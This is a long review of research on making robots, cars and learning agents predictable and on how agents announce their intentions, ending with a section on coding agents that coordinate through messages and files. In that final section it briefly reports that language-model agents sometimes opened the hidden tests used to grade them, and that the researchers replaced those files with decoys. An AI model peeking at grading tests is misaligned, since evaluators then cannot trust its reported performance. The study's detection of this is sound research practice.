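Suppose the delivery robot in the corridor has a prediction model that gives "right" a probability of 0.7 and "left" 0.3. Going left would cost the robot 1.0 and going right 1.2, perhaps because its next stop is on the left. With the penalty, the totals are

- left: 1.0 + λ × ln(1/0.3) = 1.0 + 1.204λ
- right: 1.2 + λ × ln(1/0.7) = 1.2 + 0.357λ

The robot goes left until λ exceeds 0.2 ÷ 0.847, or about 0.24, and then switches to the expected side. By switching, it accepts a small loss to do what the oncoming person expects, much as Alice does for Bob in the convoy.

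Now suppose someone has left boxes on the right, so that going right has a cost of 5. A person who could see the boxes would no longer expect the robot to go right, but the prediction model does not take them into account, so the robot still goes right if the penalty weight λ is above about 4.7. The limit on collision risk would stop it from hitting anything, but not from wasting a great deal of effort.

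Chiva Gil and colleagues produced a similar failure in simulation. A robot had to reach one of two goals, while a simulated observer initially assigned a probability of 0.7 to the other goal and updated that belief with every movement. At moderate values of λ, the robot partly followed the mistaken expectation, then guided the observer towards the right belief. At λ = 20 and λ = 40, it never completed its task. Each step towards the expected goal strengthened the observer's mistaken belief, which increased the penalty for turning back at the next step. A legible robot would have moved away from the wrong goal early on.

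They suggest two remedies for future work. λ could vary during an encounter, rising when safety is at stake. Alternatively, the planner could choose the most predictable plan among those that perform well enough, so predictability and performance would not have to be weighed on a common scale. If the corridor robot were allowed at most 0.5 of extra cost, it would go right at a cost of 1.2 but not at a cost of 5, however strong the expectation.

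### Matching a forecast

An agent can have a low divergence and still be hard to predict. If the model gives "right" a probability of 0.7, a robot that goes right at random in 70% of meetings has a divergence of zero, but an observer who always predicts "right" will be wrong three times in ten. A robot that always goes right has a divergence of 0.357 and never surprises that observer. With costs of 1.0 for left and 1.2 for right, and λ = 1, the plan that minimises the formula is to go right with a probability of 0.66. The planner avoids this result only because it represents each plan as a narrow band around a single path, which commits the robot to one side.

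The direction of the divergence matters too. The derivation gives KL(q‖p), which averages over the robot's plan. When predictions have complicated shapes, the divergence has no simple formula, so the planner has to estimate it from samples. For this estimate, the paper writes the divergence as KL(p‖q), which averages over the predicted paths instead.

The original version penalises a plan for going where the model does not predict the robot will go, while the reversed version penalises it for missing places where the model predicts the robot could go. Suppose, as before, that the model gives a probability of 0.3 to the left side of the corridor and 0.7 to the right, and that each side is half a metre from the centre line. The original penalty is lowest for a narrow plan on the right. The reversed penalty is lowest for a plan centred on the average of the predicted positions, 20 centimetres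 right of the centre line, where the model does not predict the robot will be. The difference largely disappears when the forecast has a single peak, since both versions then pull the plan towards it. It could matter more in traffic, where a model may forecast several distinct futures.

### Robots that meet other robots

In the first group experiments, robots started at the corners of a square and swapped places with the robot at the opposite corner. As in the corridor, they could all pass on the left or all pass on the right, as long as they agreed. Every robot used the same planner and a prediction model based on game theory. Chiva Gil and colleagues ran this task and two variants with other layouts 50 times each for every value of λ.

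Planning effort measures how much a robot's plan changes from one moment to the next, so it is low when the robot anticipates the others well. Raising λ from 0 to 5 reduced planning effort from 2.12 to 0.50 in the symmetrical task, from 0.88 to 0.19 in an asymmetrical one, and from 0.97 to 0.31 in a double crossing. Most of the reduction in the symmetrical task came with the first increase in λ, to 2.5, which brought planning effort down to 0.52. The robots also accelerated less and turned less.

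The penalty has this effect because the prediction model slightly favours one of the solutions. If the two sides are otherwise equally good, even a forecast of 51% for "right" makes the penalty smaller on the right for every robot. They all choose that side, so the forecast comes true far more than 51% of the time. Chiva Gil and colleagues call the result a "soft social convention". The model does not have to be accurate at first, as long as all the robots use it and it favours one side. At exactly 50%, the penalty would be the same on both sides and would not help the robots choose.

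The next tests put simulated cars at a T-junction and at a lane merge, with a prediction model learned from traffic data. Without the penalty, the cars often got stuck. Each car slowed down, so the model predicted that it would keep hesitating, and neither went first. This happened in 30% of the 30 runs at the junction and in 73.3% of those at the merge. With λ at 2.5 or 5, there were no deadlocks in either place. At the merge, the joining car consistently gave way, as human drivers usually do. The prediction model had learned this rule from its training data, and nobody had programmed it into the planner.

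Planning effort rose in these tests, from 1.37 to 2.51 at the junction. Chiva Gil and colleagues explain that the model's forecasts did not exactly match the lane the car had to follow, so the car kept making small corrections. Cars stuck in a deadlock also have little reason to change their plans, which would make the figure for λ = 0 misleadingly low. The average distance travelled at the junction, a plainer measure, rose from 30 metres to 51 with λ at 2.5 and to 47 with λ at 5.

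### Replayed human drivers

In the last experiment, a simulated car drove through four scenes that the self-driving company Waymo had recorded in real traffic, while the other road users repeated their recorded movements. The car's prediction model, trained on similar recordings, forecast three possible futures for up to 11 road users at a time. The values of λ are much larger here because the planner's costs were on a different scale.

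| Scene | Runs with a collision at λ = 0, 75 and 120 | Average distance driven at λ = 0, 75 and 120 |
|---|---|---|
| First crossing | 43.3%, 0%, 0% | 74.5 m, 68.4 m, 55.8 m |
| Second crossing | 86.6%, 0%, 23.3% | 75.8 m, 55.4 m, 37.5 m |
| Intersection | 26.6%, 0%, 0% | 69.7 m, 72.7 m, 71.9 m |
| Emergency | 53.3%, 0%, 0% | 61.4 m, 68.9 m, 60.1 m |

The moderate penalty eliminated all collisions. With the strongest penalty, some collisions occurred again at the second crossing, and the distance the car covered there was halved. Each figure comes from 30 runs of a scene the researchers selected because it called for human-like interaction, so the rates do not apply to traffic in general.

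Chiva Gil and colleagues attribute the improvement to the car's own forecasts. Its prediction model learned from scenes in which everybody drove like a human, so when the car drives very differently, the model has to extrapolate and may wrongly forecast that another driver will yield. Behaving as expected keeps the car in situations that the model can handle. In all four scenes, the car also stayed closer to the original human driver's path each time λ increased. These results can't show that people find the car easier to anticipate, because the recorded drivers do not react to it.

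That second finding may have a simpler explanation. The human driver presumably got through the scene without hitting anyone, so the recorded path is safe against this traffic, and the penalty pulls the car towards it. Replay is also unfair to a car that drives sensibly but differently, because a recorded driver will not brake for it. For *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) collected 2,636 scenes in which a car departs from its recorded path in a feasible way that others ought to respond to. When the surrounding traffic repeated its recorded movements, it collided with the car in 83% of the scenes. They had picked scenes where a conflict was likely, so the figure does not estimate replay's usual error.

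Replayed traffic can still make sense for testing the car's own forecasts. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trains with reactive traffic but tests with replayed traffic, on the grounds that results from simulated drivers would reflect the quality of the simulation as well as that of the car. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces simulated drivers that follow a fixed rule with ones that have learned to react from data, and reports that they are more realistic and more varied. Chiva Gil and colleagues tested their method with partners that react, but those were robots running the same planner. Whether a human driver coordinates better with such a car remains untested.

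### Rewarding agents for meeting expectations

The penalty above acts while a robot plans and needs no further training. Earlier work trained agents to be predictable. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) took the idea for *ELIGN* from swarms and herds, in which animals coordinate by predicting their nearest neighbours. Each agent learns a model that predicts its next observation from its current observation and action. Besides the task reward, the agent gets a bonus that is larger the more closely the outcome matches what its neighbours would have predicted.

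An agent can't access its neighbours' models, so it substitutes its own, applied to the part of the scene that it and each neighbour can both see. This assumes that the neighbours have learned similar models. Ma and colleagues found that the approximation worked well when the agents were alike.

In one task, three agents had to occupy three places at once, and each could see only its immediate surroundings. Teams averaged 139 points without a bonus, 141 with a bonus for matching their neighbours' expectations, and 156 with a bonus for matching only their own model's predictions. These differences are uncertain because each method had only five training runs and the standard error for teams without a bonus was almost 14 points. The clearest change was in how agents divided the work. When all of them started at equal distances from the places, agents without the bonus tended to head for the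 same one, while agents with it spread out.

When the team grew to six agents of different sizes and speeds, both versions of the bonus for matching expectations scored higher than no bonus (639 and 647 points against 617), but a curiosity reward, which encourages agents to seek out surprises, scored 703. Ma and colleagues suggest that agents that differ are harder to predict, so the bonus may reward the wrong behaviour. In another test, adding noise to the prediction models also lowered performance. For competitive games, the researchers reversed the bonus so that agents learned to surprise their opponents, and this worked best in most of the games.

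Their formula gives the model the agent's action as an input, so the bonus depends on whether the action's consequences are predictable. An agent could therefore choose its actions erratically without losing any of the bonus. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method for making the actions themselves predictable, in which agents learn to predict their teammates' actions and to act as their teammates predict. Learning to predict reduced the prediction error considerably, and learning to be predictable reduced it further. The error rose again once the agents began to master the task, because the task reward then outweighed the reward for predictability.

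*DCIR* (2023) argues that rewards like ELIGN's push agents to behave consistently all the time, although a team sometimes needs its members to do different things. It proposes that agents learn when to behave consistently. Ma and colleagues had left open the similar question of when to encourage curiosity and when to encourage predictability.

### Lowering the entropy of behaviour

Another approach does without any model of the observer. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, define predictability by how much new uncertainty an agent's behaviour produces at each step, on average over a long run. This is its entropy rate. A corridor robot that picks a side at random with equal chances produces 1 bit per meeting, one that goes right 70% of the time produces 0.88 bits, and one that always goes left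 produces none. The agent learns to maximise

(ordinary reward) − k × (entropy rate)

where k plays the same part as λ.

The entropy rate is awkward to use as a reward because it depends on the agent's whole policy, while learning algorithms need a reward for each action. Jarne Ornia and colleagues replace it with the uncertainty about what happens next once the agent has chosen its action. Like the bonus in ELIGN, this ignores any randomness in the choice itself. But they prove that at least one deterministic policy minimises the replacement, and that any deterministic policy that does so also minimises the true entropy rate. In practice, the agent learns to predict the next state of its surroundings and receives a lower reward where its predictions tend to be wrong.

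On a simulated highway, cars trained this way stopped overtaking and drove about 10% more slowly than cars trained by the same method without the entropy term. They received less reward per step because the task rewarded speed, but their episodes lasted longer and their total reward was higher, at 20.9 compared with 18.9. In a roundabout, the cars learned to keep a constant high speed. Most of the uncertainty in that scene came from the roundabout, so leaving it quickly lowered the entropy rate. A driver waiting to enter might well find these cars no more predictable.

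An agent with a low entropy rate can still act in ways a newcomer doesn't expect. The Texas robot always moved into the left-hand lane, so the entropy rate of its choice of side was close to zero, but it still surprised pedestrians. The divergence penalty for this habit would be high wherever people expect the robot on the right.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues do not claim that every agent should have a low entropy rate, and they note that avoiding uncertain situations may keep an agent from finding the best behaviour. The later *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) also minimises entropy, but it measures the entropy of the agent's sequence of actions, given the situations it encounters. It therefore does address randomness in the choice of action.

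### Anchoring agents to human behaviour

Agents can also use recordings of people to learn what people expect. This matters most for agents that train by self-play, in which every agent in the simulation is a copy of the same learner. Copies easily settle on a convention that works only among themselves. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024) points out that cars trained in this way have no reason to prefer one side of the road to the other.

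Researchers first trained a reference policy to imitate 30 minutes of human driving. Then they trained cars by self-play, with a small penalty for diverging from the reference. In 10,000 new scenes, cars trained without the penalty collided 8.9% of the time among copies of themselves and 27.3% of the time among replayed human drivers. With the penalty, the figures were 6.4% and 14.7%. The reference policy reached its goal in only about half of the scenes, but the cars learned to ignore many of its mistakes because they were also rewarded for reaching their goals.

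*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) uses a much larger reference model, trained on Waymo's recordings. The model receives data on the whole scene, while each car observes only what is near it, so the cars can learn from a better-informed forecast than they could make themselves. *SPACeR* also reverses the direction of the divergence. It averages over the car's own policy, which penalises the car for doing things that people don't, whereas Cornelisse and Vinitsky average over the human reference, which penalises the car for neglecting things that people do.

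The most recent version needs little human data. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) combined 30 minutes of human driving with the equivalent of about 60 years of self-play. When the cars drove among replayed recordings of human drivers, adding the human data reduced the rate of at-fault collisions from 2.1% to 0.7%. Cars trained without the human data reached their goals in 38 steps on average, while those trained with it took 64, kept larger gaps and yielded at intersections. In the 200 most difficult scenes, the rate of at-fault collisions was still between 2.1% and 2.8%.

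Cornelisse and colleagues also trained cars directly against replayed traffic. These cars did even better in the replay test, with at-fault collision rates of 0.2% to 0.3%, but their rates were 0.8% to 1.2% when the cars around them were copies that could react. A car can therefore score very well in a replay test partly by adapting to drivers who never respond. Cornelisse and colleagues treat the replayed drivers as a proxy and leave open how far the results carry over to real roads.

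### Whose prediction model?

The divergence penalty helps only if the robot's model resembles what the others expect. Suppose two robots meet in the corridor. The first robot's model gives everyone a 0.7 probability of going right, while the second's gives everyone a 0.7 probability of going left. Each robot chooses the side its model favours, which is also the best response to what it expects the other to do. They block each other, and a stronger penalty makes this more likely. With a shared model, they would have passed each other without exchanging a message.

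Chiva Gil and colleagues acknowledge that their method often implies a shared model. They consider this realistic in a warehouse, where one operator can install the same model in every vehicle and the model then sets the working norms. For public roads, they propose that car manufacturers jointly develop a prediction model and adopt it as an industry standard. They argue that without a common convention, companies might compete by programming their cars to exploit other cars.

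The proposal has an advantage over a central controller because each car plans for itself and needs no connection to the others. It is also more flexible than a rule book, because a model can forecast what will happen in situations that no rule covers. But the forecast at the merge determined which car gave way. If every car ran the same model, that model would decide thousands of such cases a day, so manufacturers that agreed on a model would also be agreeing on which cars wait. A company whose customers waited more often than others would have a reason to leave the standard, or to ignore it when nobody could tell.

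A standard among manufacturers would not bind pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers either. The model could learn from recordings of them, as the reference policies above do, and the cars would then conform to human habits as well as to each other. This works only to the extent that people share the same habits. A model trained in a city where drivers let others merge would make cars confidently expect the same courtesy in a city where drivers don't. Updating the model for the new city solves that problem, but until every car has the update, cars with the old version will meet cars with the new one, and their models will disagree, as the two robots' models do.

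## Telling others what an agent intends to do

Two robots with conflicting prediction models will keep blocking each other in a corridor, but a single message can prevent this. If one robot announces "I'm going right" and the other believes it, their models' predictions no longer matter. A message can also announce plans that movement would reveal too late, such as a turn a minute away. But every message takes time to send and effort to interpret, so designers have to decide which messages are worth sending.

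### What one announcement is worth

If neither robot can predict the other and each picks left or right with equal probability, they block each other in half of their meetings, so each earns 0.5 per meeting on average. If one robot announces its side before it moves, and the other believes it and takes the same side, they always pass and each earns 1.

Announcements can be reversed or lost in transmission. If one in ten arrives reversed, so that the receiver hears "left" when the sender meant "right", the robots block each other in 10% of meetings. If one in ten is lost instead, they block each other in only 5% of meetings, because a receiver that gets no message has to guess, and is correct half the time.

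Only one robot should adjust to the other's announcement. If one announces "left" just as the other announces "right", and each then switches to the side it heard, they still block each other. The sender has to stick to its announcement, or the robots need a rule about which one gives way.

An announcement is less useful to a receiver that can already predict the sender fairly well. The table covers a case where one message in ten arrives reversed, and the receiver knows both this and how often the sender goes right.

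| How often the sender goes right | Meetings blocked without a message | Meetings blocked with a message | Gain in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 10% | 0.40 |
| 80% | 20% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 95% | 5% | 5% | 0 |

In the last case, the receiver should ignore the message, because over 1,000 meetings it would hear "left" 140 times and the sender would be going right in 95 of them. If the time and battery power used by each message are equivalent to losing 0.05 in reward, sending one is worthwhile only in the first two cases.

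The sender can reduce the messaging penalty further by sending a message only when it is about to do something unexpected. If it goes right 80% of the time and both robots know that silence means "right", it needs to announce only its moves to the left. This cuts the average penalty from 0.05 to 0.01 per meeting. If one message in ten gets lost, the robots block each other in only 2% of meetings. Drivers use indicators similarly, since a car that isn't signalling at a junction is normally going straight on.

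### What a message can contain

Suppose there are boxes on the right-hand side of the corridor, where the delivery robot can see them but the oncoming robot can't. The delivery robot could send any of these messages:

- what it sees: "There are boxes on the right."
- its next action: "I'm moving left."
- its goal: "I'm going to the lift."
- its imagined path: "I'll keep left for five metres, pass the boxes and move back to the right."

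A receiver told only about the boxes still has to work out what the sender will do about them. Knowing the next action is enough for the first few seconds, but the receiver won't expect the move back to the right. From the goal alone, it can't tell which side the robot will take. The path provides all of this information, but it takes the longest to send and goes out of date if the sender changes its plan.

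Agents that learn to communicate usually exchange short lists of numbers, not sentences. In *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-Task Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2025) sort earlier systems into those that send encoded observations and those that send intended actions. Their own agents encode what they observe, but training also rewards messages that help predict the sender's action.

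Sharing observations helps when agents see different things, but observations contain little information about the future. Kim, Park and Sung (2021), in *Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car's indicator, which shows what the driver will do rather than what the driver can see. In their experiments, agents that sent their current observation and action did about as well as agents that sent nothing. Messages took one step to arrive, so these were already out of date when received.

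### How agents share an imagined future

The method that Kim and colleagues propose, Intention Sharing, has each agent imagine what it will do over the next few steps and send a summary. At every step, an agent does the following:

1. It observes its surroundings, reads the messages that the others sent at the previous step, and chooses an action.
2. A first prediction model estimates what the other agents are about to do.
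3. A second model uses this estimate, together with the agent's observation and its own action, to predict how the observation will change.
4. The agent feeds the predicted observation into its own policy, along with the messages it has already received, to find out what it would do next.
5. It repeats the prediction until it has an imagined path of a fixed length, for example five steps including the present one.
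6. It weights the steps by importance, combines them into one short message and sends it to all the others.

The weights come from attention, a technique that is also central to large language models. The agent turns the messages it has received into a list of numbers, q, and each imagined step h into another list, k, of the same length, d. The score of a step is

s(h) = (q · k(h)) ÷ √d

where q · k(h) means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The weight of the step is then

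w(h) = exp(s(h)) ÷ (the sum of exp(s) over all steps)

If three steps have scores of 2, 0 and 1, their weights are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, so the first step has the most influence on the message. The weights depend on the messages received, so an agent can emphasise a different part of its plan after hearing from the other agents.

The two prediction models learn by comparing their forecasts with what happened. The attention part learns from the receivers, because training adjusts it in whatever direction would have helped all the agents choose better actions. The resulting message is three or five numbers with no assigned meaning, so receivers have to learn how to use it.

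Kim and colleagues tested the method, Intention Sharing, on three tasks. In the first, agents had to catch nine stationary targets, and in the hardest version four agents had to split into pairs because each target took two agents to catch. In the second, three agents had to reach assigned places without colliding. In the third, agents had to cross a road junction without knowing one another's routes. Intention Sharing worked better than not communicating and better than four other ways of communicating. When the four agents had to form pairs, sharing intentions still helped, but three methods in which agents learned to send past and present information worked no better than not communicating.

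Sharing imagined paths accounted for at least part of the improvement. An agent that imagines its future may plan better even if it shares nothing, so Kim and colleagues also tested agents that used their own imagined paths without sending them. These agents did worse than those that shared.

In one episode with three agents, the first and third agents both initially planned to go left. After one exchange of messages, the third headed for the targets near the centre instead, while the first continued left. The third agent's first message had therefore announced a plan it never carried out. This is a general limit of the method, because each message describes what the sender would do if the others' latest messages stayed the same. Forecasts are least accurate at the start of an episode, when no messages have arrived yet.

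The agents also learned to give the present more weight than any other single step, even though the system was built to share intentions. With five steps to choose from, agents that could see everything gave an average weight of 0.33 to the present and 0.20 to the most distant step. Agents with limited sight gave 0.32 to the present, 0.22 to the next step and 0.14 to the last.

### Plans compared with a learned signal

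Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh (2025), in *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, compared a similar method with one in which agents had to invent their own signal. Two agents moved around a grid and had 200 steps to occupy two different goal squares. Each could see no more than two squares away. In the invented-signal method, an agent could send a 0 or a 1 at each step, and the pair had to discover a use for it. In the other method, each agent imagined its next three steps and compressed them into a message.

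| Grid | No messages | Invented signal | Imagined plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10×10 | 0% | 30.8% | 99.9% |
| 15×15 | 0% | 12.2% | 96.5% |

The gap is large, but the two kinds of message differed in size as well as content. The plan message had eight parts with eight possible values each, which allows 16.8 million messages, while the invented signal allowed two. Allowing more messages did not help the agents that had to invent a signal. When Hill and colleagues gave them more than three possible messages per step, their success rate never exceeded 1%, apparently because there were too many possibilities to learn from a reward that came only at the end.

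The invented signal also had very little effect in an earlier test on a 6×6 grid. When Hill and colleagues replaced every message with a 0, the success rate fell only from 89.4% to 88.6% when agents could see the whole grid, and from 31.9% to 30.3% when they couldn't.

The silent agents scored 0% more because of how they were trained than because the task requires communication. Two agents that each followed a fixed circuit of the 10×10 grid and stopped at the first free goal should usually succeed within 200 steps without any messages. The experiment also can't show that sharing plans works better than sharing observations, as the paper's title suggests, because the imagined path starts from an encoding of what the agent sees, and the agents could have learned to use the message to pass on a goal's position. The experiment does show that agents learn to communicate much more easily when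 designers build in a forecast and a structured message.

### Cars that share their next moves

Driving is a harder test because the agents move fast and have more to observe. In *IntNet*, Parada, Yu and Angeloudis (2026) trained simulated cars that communicate twice at each step. A car first sends a summary of what it observes and the probabilities its policy gave to each action at the previous step, such as 0.7 for keeping its speed, 0.2 for slowing down and 0.1 for moving into the left lane.

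The car then predicts what it will observe over the next two steps, calculates the probability its policy would give each action, and sends these probabilities too. They have a fixed meaning, unlike the numbers in Intention Sharing, and show how strongly the policy favors an action.

Parada and colleagues compared IntNet with no communication and with three earlier methods that mainly share observations. The figures are the percentages of test runs in which every communicating car arrived safely.

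| Method | Highway | Intersection | Lane merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 62.6% | 65.3% | 10.3% |
| IC3Net | 59.5% | 70.7% | 10.5% |
| CommNet | 64.1% | 41.0% | 26.3% |
| MAGIC | 77.6% | 75.4% | 66.1% |
| IntNet | 97.1% | 89.7% | 93.2% |

Sharing intentions helped most at the merge, where cars have to coordinate which goes first. IntNet also handled crowding better. With ten cars at the intersection, it had collisions in 5.2% of runs, compared with 15.4% for IC3Net. Each method had only three training runs, and scores varied by several points between them, but that variation is too small to explain the advantage at the merge.

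Parada and colleagues tried forecasting one to six steps ahead at the merge, and success declined beyond two. Each forecast builds on the one before it, so errors accumulate, and a detailed but wrong plan can mislead a receiver more than no plan. Kim and colleagues could forecast five steps ahead in their simpler tasks, though seven slowed learning.

The experiments leave out delayed and lost messages, which Parada and colleagues plan to study. This omission is important because the system's useful forecasts cover only two steps, so a message that arrives two steps late describes moves the sender has already made.

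### When messages get in the way

A common objection to explicit messages is that they overload the receiver. If every agent writes to every other, four agents send 12 messages per step and ten send 90. Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026) warn in *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* that poor messages can overload a learning agent and make it perform worse. The intersection results support this, since cars using CommNet arrived in only 41.0% of runs, compared with 65.3% for cars that sent no messages.

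Designers have responded by having agents send fewer or smaller messages. IntNet includes a scheduler that learns which cars should be in contact at each moment. At the intersection, it used 41% of the possible links. The success rate was 88.2%, compared with 86.3% when all the cars in range exchanged messages. This difference is well within normal variation, so communicating less did not noticeably lower the success rate. The cars exchanged most of their messages as they approached the junction and few as they left it. Zhu and colleagues' system similarly scores how important each sender is to each receiver and drops messages that score below a threshold.

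Pina and colleagues reduce the size of messages instead. They train agents to send messages that help predict the sender's next observation, then compress those messages with a standard signal-processing technique that loses some detail. They report that teams still performed well after considerable compression.

The objection therefore applies mainly to agents that tell everybody everything. It is harder to answer when the receiver is a person, because a designer can't retrain a person's attention.

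### Messages for people

People can't use a list of learned numbers, so an agent needs to communicate its intentions in a form they understand and at a time when they can take them in. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (Li, Chiossi and colleagues, 2025) organises these choices along three dimensions.

An agent's communication can be described along three dimensions. The first is what the agent communicates, which can be its current state, its reasoning or what it will do next. The second is the level of the task. Operational messages concern immediate actions, tactical ones a short sequence of steps, and strategic ones overall goals. Li and colleagues also use this dimension to address when to communicate, because a message about an immediate action has to arrive at once, while one about a strategy can wait for a quiet moment. The third is the channel, which may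 be sight, sound or touch.

With three options on each dimension, there are 27 kinds of message. Li and colleagues illustrate three of them:

- A delivery drone beeps as it descends, so people nearby know that it is there. This is a message about its state, at the operational level, through sound.
- A robot that is helping a worker to drill makes a wearable device vibrate when it has finished lining up and is ready to move. This is a message about its understanding of the task, at the tactical level, through touch.
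- A car projects two possible routes to the airport onto the road, with their times and costs, before the driver sets off. This is a message about future plans, at the strategic level, through sight.

The scheme helps designers notice options they have overlooked, such as using touch for strategic messages. It also separates messages that reveal an intention from those that only help people guess it. For example, the drone's beep draws attention but doesn't show where the drone will land, so a bystander still has to work that out from its movement.

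Li and colleagues do not test the scheme in an experiment. Linking timing to the level of the task also doesn't always work. If a car changes its destination to a hospital halfway through a journey, that is a strategic change, but the passenger should hear about it immediately. Li and colleagues warn that extra detail improves trust only up to a point, after which it distracts. People may need only a brief cue for a familiar task, but reasons and forecasts for a new one.

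People can also doubt the reasons an agent gives. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017) gave a robot a way to calculate whether to continue a task or speak to its human partner, either to tell the partner what to do or to explain its own actions. Commands worked best and did not reduce people's trust in the robot, but many participants doubted that its explanations were true. An explanation helps only if the listener believes it, while people can act on a command without knowing the robot's reasons.

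### Which part of a plan to mention first

Plans often have many steps, and a robot that recites all of them in order may take a long time to reach the interesting part. Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, have the robot choose the statement that would most improve the listener's understanding. The score of a statement, o, is

gain(o) = log P(o | the robot's plan) − log (average of P(o | plan) over all the plans the listener considers possible)

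A statement scores highly if it fits the robot's plan and few of the alternatives. Suppose a listener considers four plans equally likely, and each statement rules out the plans it doesn't fit. "I will go to the central corridor" fits all four, so it provides no information. "I will leave by the bottom door" fits two and provides 1 bit. "I will pick up a red circle" fits only the true plan, so it provides 2 bits. A statement about something that isn't in the plan scores minus infinity, so a robot that follows the formula never chooses a false one.

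Persiani and Hellström tested this with ten people, who imagined meeting a robot in a warehouse and asking what it was doing. In each of 12 on-screen scenarios, the robot had to collect two objects and leave by one of three doors. Participants read its planned actions one at a time and picked its goal from three options or said they didn't know. The robot listed its actions in plan order, in reverse order or with the most informative first.

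Plans had about nine actions on average. With the most informative order, 85% of guesses were correct after 20% of the plan, or about two actions. Reaching that level took half the plan in reverse order and nearly all of it in plan order. Reverse order does fairly well because the last actions in a plan usually achieve the goal, and a robot would have little reason to achieve one goal on its way to an unrelated one.

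Ten people is a small sample, though the differences between the informative order and both other orders were statistically significant. The test also favoured the informative order because it asked about goals. In one plan, the robot began by going to the central corridor. A person standing there would want to hear this first, even though it reveals almost nothing about the goal. Persiani and Hellström also assume that the listener has an exact model of how the robot plans, which a visitor to a warehouse would not have.

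*The Mirror Agent Model* places this method in a wider framework. The robot estimates what the observer believes and measures how far that belief is from the truth. It can use this measure to choose both what it says and how it moves. A designer could therefore compare having the robot say something with having it take a detour, and use whichever corrects the observer's belief with less effort.

### Displays on self-driving cars

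Where there are no traffic lights, pedestrians use a car's speed, its distance and sometimes the driver's gaze to judge whether it will stop. Slowing down is ambiguous, because the car may be giving way to a pedestrian or only reacting to traffic ahead. Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024) included both cases in an experiment in *Hello, is it me you’re Stopping for?*. A self-driving car may have no driver to look at, so researchers have tried adding lights, words and symbols to the outside of the car.

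On a simple road, these displays seem to help. *Wait or cross?* (2026) describes an earlier virtual-reality experiment in which 51 people crossed a one-lane road. They started crossing earlier and felt safer when self-driving cars had displays. When only some of the cars had displays, people became more cautious towards the cars without them. They had apparently begun to treat the lack of a message as a signal, although a car without a display is just as likely to stop.

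Roads with several lanes are more difficult. In *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026), 45 people crossed a virtual four-lane street while a headset tracked their eyes. Some cars had no display. Others showed either a description of the car's behaviour, such as "Braking" or "Driving", or an instruction to "Walk" or "Stop". Both kinds of display increased mental effort and distraction. Descriptions were more demanding than instructions, and people who saw them looked longer at the displays and more widely at cars in the other lane.

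Instructions such as "Walk" were easier to process than messages such as "Braking", but they caused more misjudgements when cars in different lanes behaved differently. People were misled mainly when a car in another lane was yielding and the car they had to deal with was not. A car's "Walk" sign sounds like advice about the whole street, but it is accurate only for the lane in front of that car. People are less likely to apply "Braking" to other cars. The participants were between 20 and 28 years old, and 35 of the 45 worked or did research in transport, so the results may not hold for children or older people.

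Another danger is that people who find a car's display reliable may stop checking what the car is doing. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues, 2020), 60 people each made 50 crossings in a simulator. The display normally came on when a car was yielding, but in two trials it came on when the car did not yield. Ye and colleagues cite this work as evidence that messages can prompt people to cross too early, even when it is unsafe.

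Experience gives people poor protection against such failures. If a display is wrong 1% of the time, a pedestrian still has a 61% chance of seeing 50 correct messages in a row. Suppose being hit is 10,000 times as bad as a short wait. Relying on the display alone then makes sense only if it is wrong less than about once in 10,000 crossings, and nobody can learn that from 50 crossings. In the corridor, a reversed message delayed the robots once, so an error rate of 10% was tolerable.

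The timing of the display may affect how easily people can check it. Kaleefathullah and colleagues turned the display on one second before the car began to brake for some participants and one second after for others. The early display gives people more time, but they have to trust it because the car hasn't started to slow down. With the later display, they can compare the message with what the car is doing. These failures were unintentional, and deliberately false messages raise further problems.

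### What coding agents tell one another

Language-model agents can write to each other in ordinary sentences, so they can explain a plan in any amount of detail. In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) measured how agents use this ability across 1,902 runs in which up to 16 agents, all using the same model, wrote a program in a shared workspace. In one task, each agent had part of a specification and the team had to combine the parts. In the other, the program was a chain of steps, and each agent wrote one or more consecutive steps.

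When agents shared a specification, teams of two sent about 6 messages per run, teams of four about 29 and teams of eight about 71. Most of this growth came from agents contacting each other for the first time, so messaging may not become unmanageable as quickly as the totals suggest. As teams grew from two to eight, the average number of messages an agent sent to each teammate fell from about 3 to 1.3. The specification had only four parts, so in teams of eight, half the agents had nothing to do, and they sent 62% of the messages.

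In a longer chain with work for everyone, the number of messages stopped growing with team size, and teams of eight and 16 both sent about 47. The larger teams had switched from messaging individuals to messaging the whole team, and 12 of the 20 runs with 16 agents used only these broadcasts.

Files can also help avoid repetition, because an agent writes a file once and many others can read it. Requiring teams of eight agents to coordinate through files reduced the text they generated by about 42% when they shared a specification. The same rule increased it by 10% in the chain, where agents already passed their work along in files. The best channel therefore depends on how the work is divided.

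These figures are somewhat uncertain. When Destefanis and Aste ran one configuration twice, teams averaged 31.4 messages the first time and 2.0 the second. They also found that agents had sometimes opened the hidden tests used to grade their work. After they replaced the test files with decoys and ran 244 more trials, agents still shifted from messages to files.

Runs with more messages failed somewhat more often, although this may be because teams in difficulty have more to discuss. The clearest failure was on an eight-step program for calculating invoices. Teams of two and four agents succeeded in nine runs out of ten, but teams of eight, with one step per agent, failed in all ten.

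Every failure concerned rounding. The specification required the agent handling tax to pass on an unrounded figure and the agent handling the invoice to round everything once at the end. In smaller teams, one agent wrote both steps and could see the whole rule, but in teams of eight, each half belonged to a different agent. All ten teams discussed rounding without settling it.

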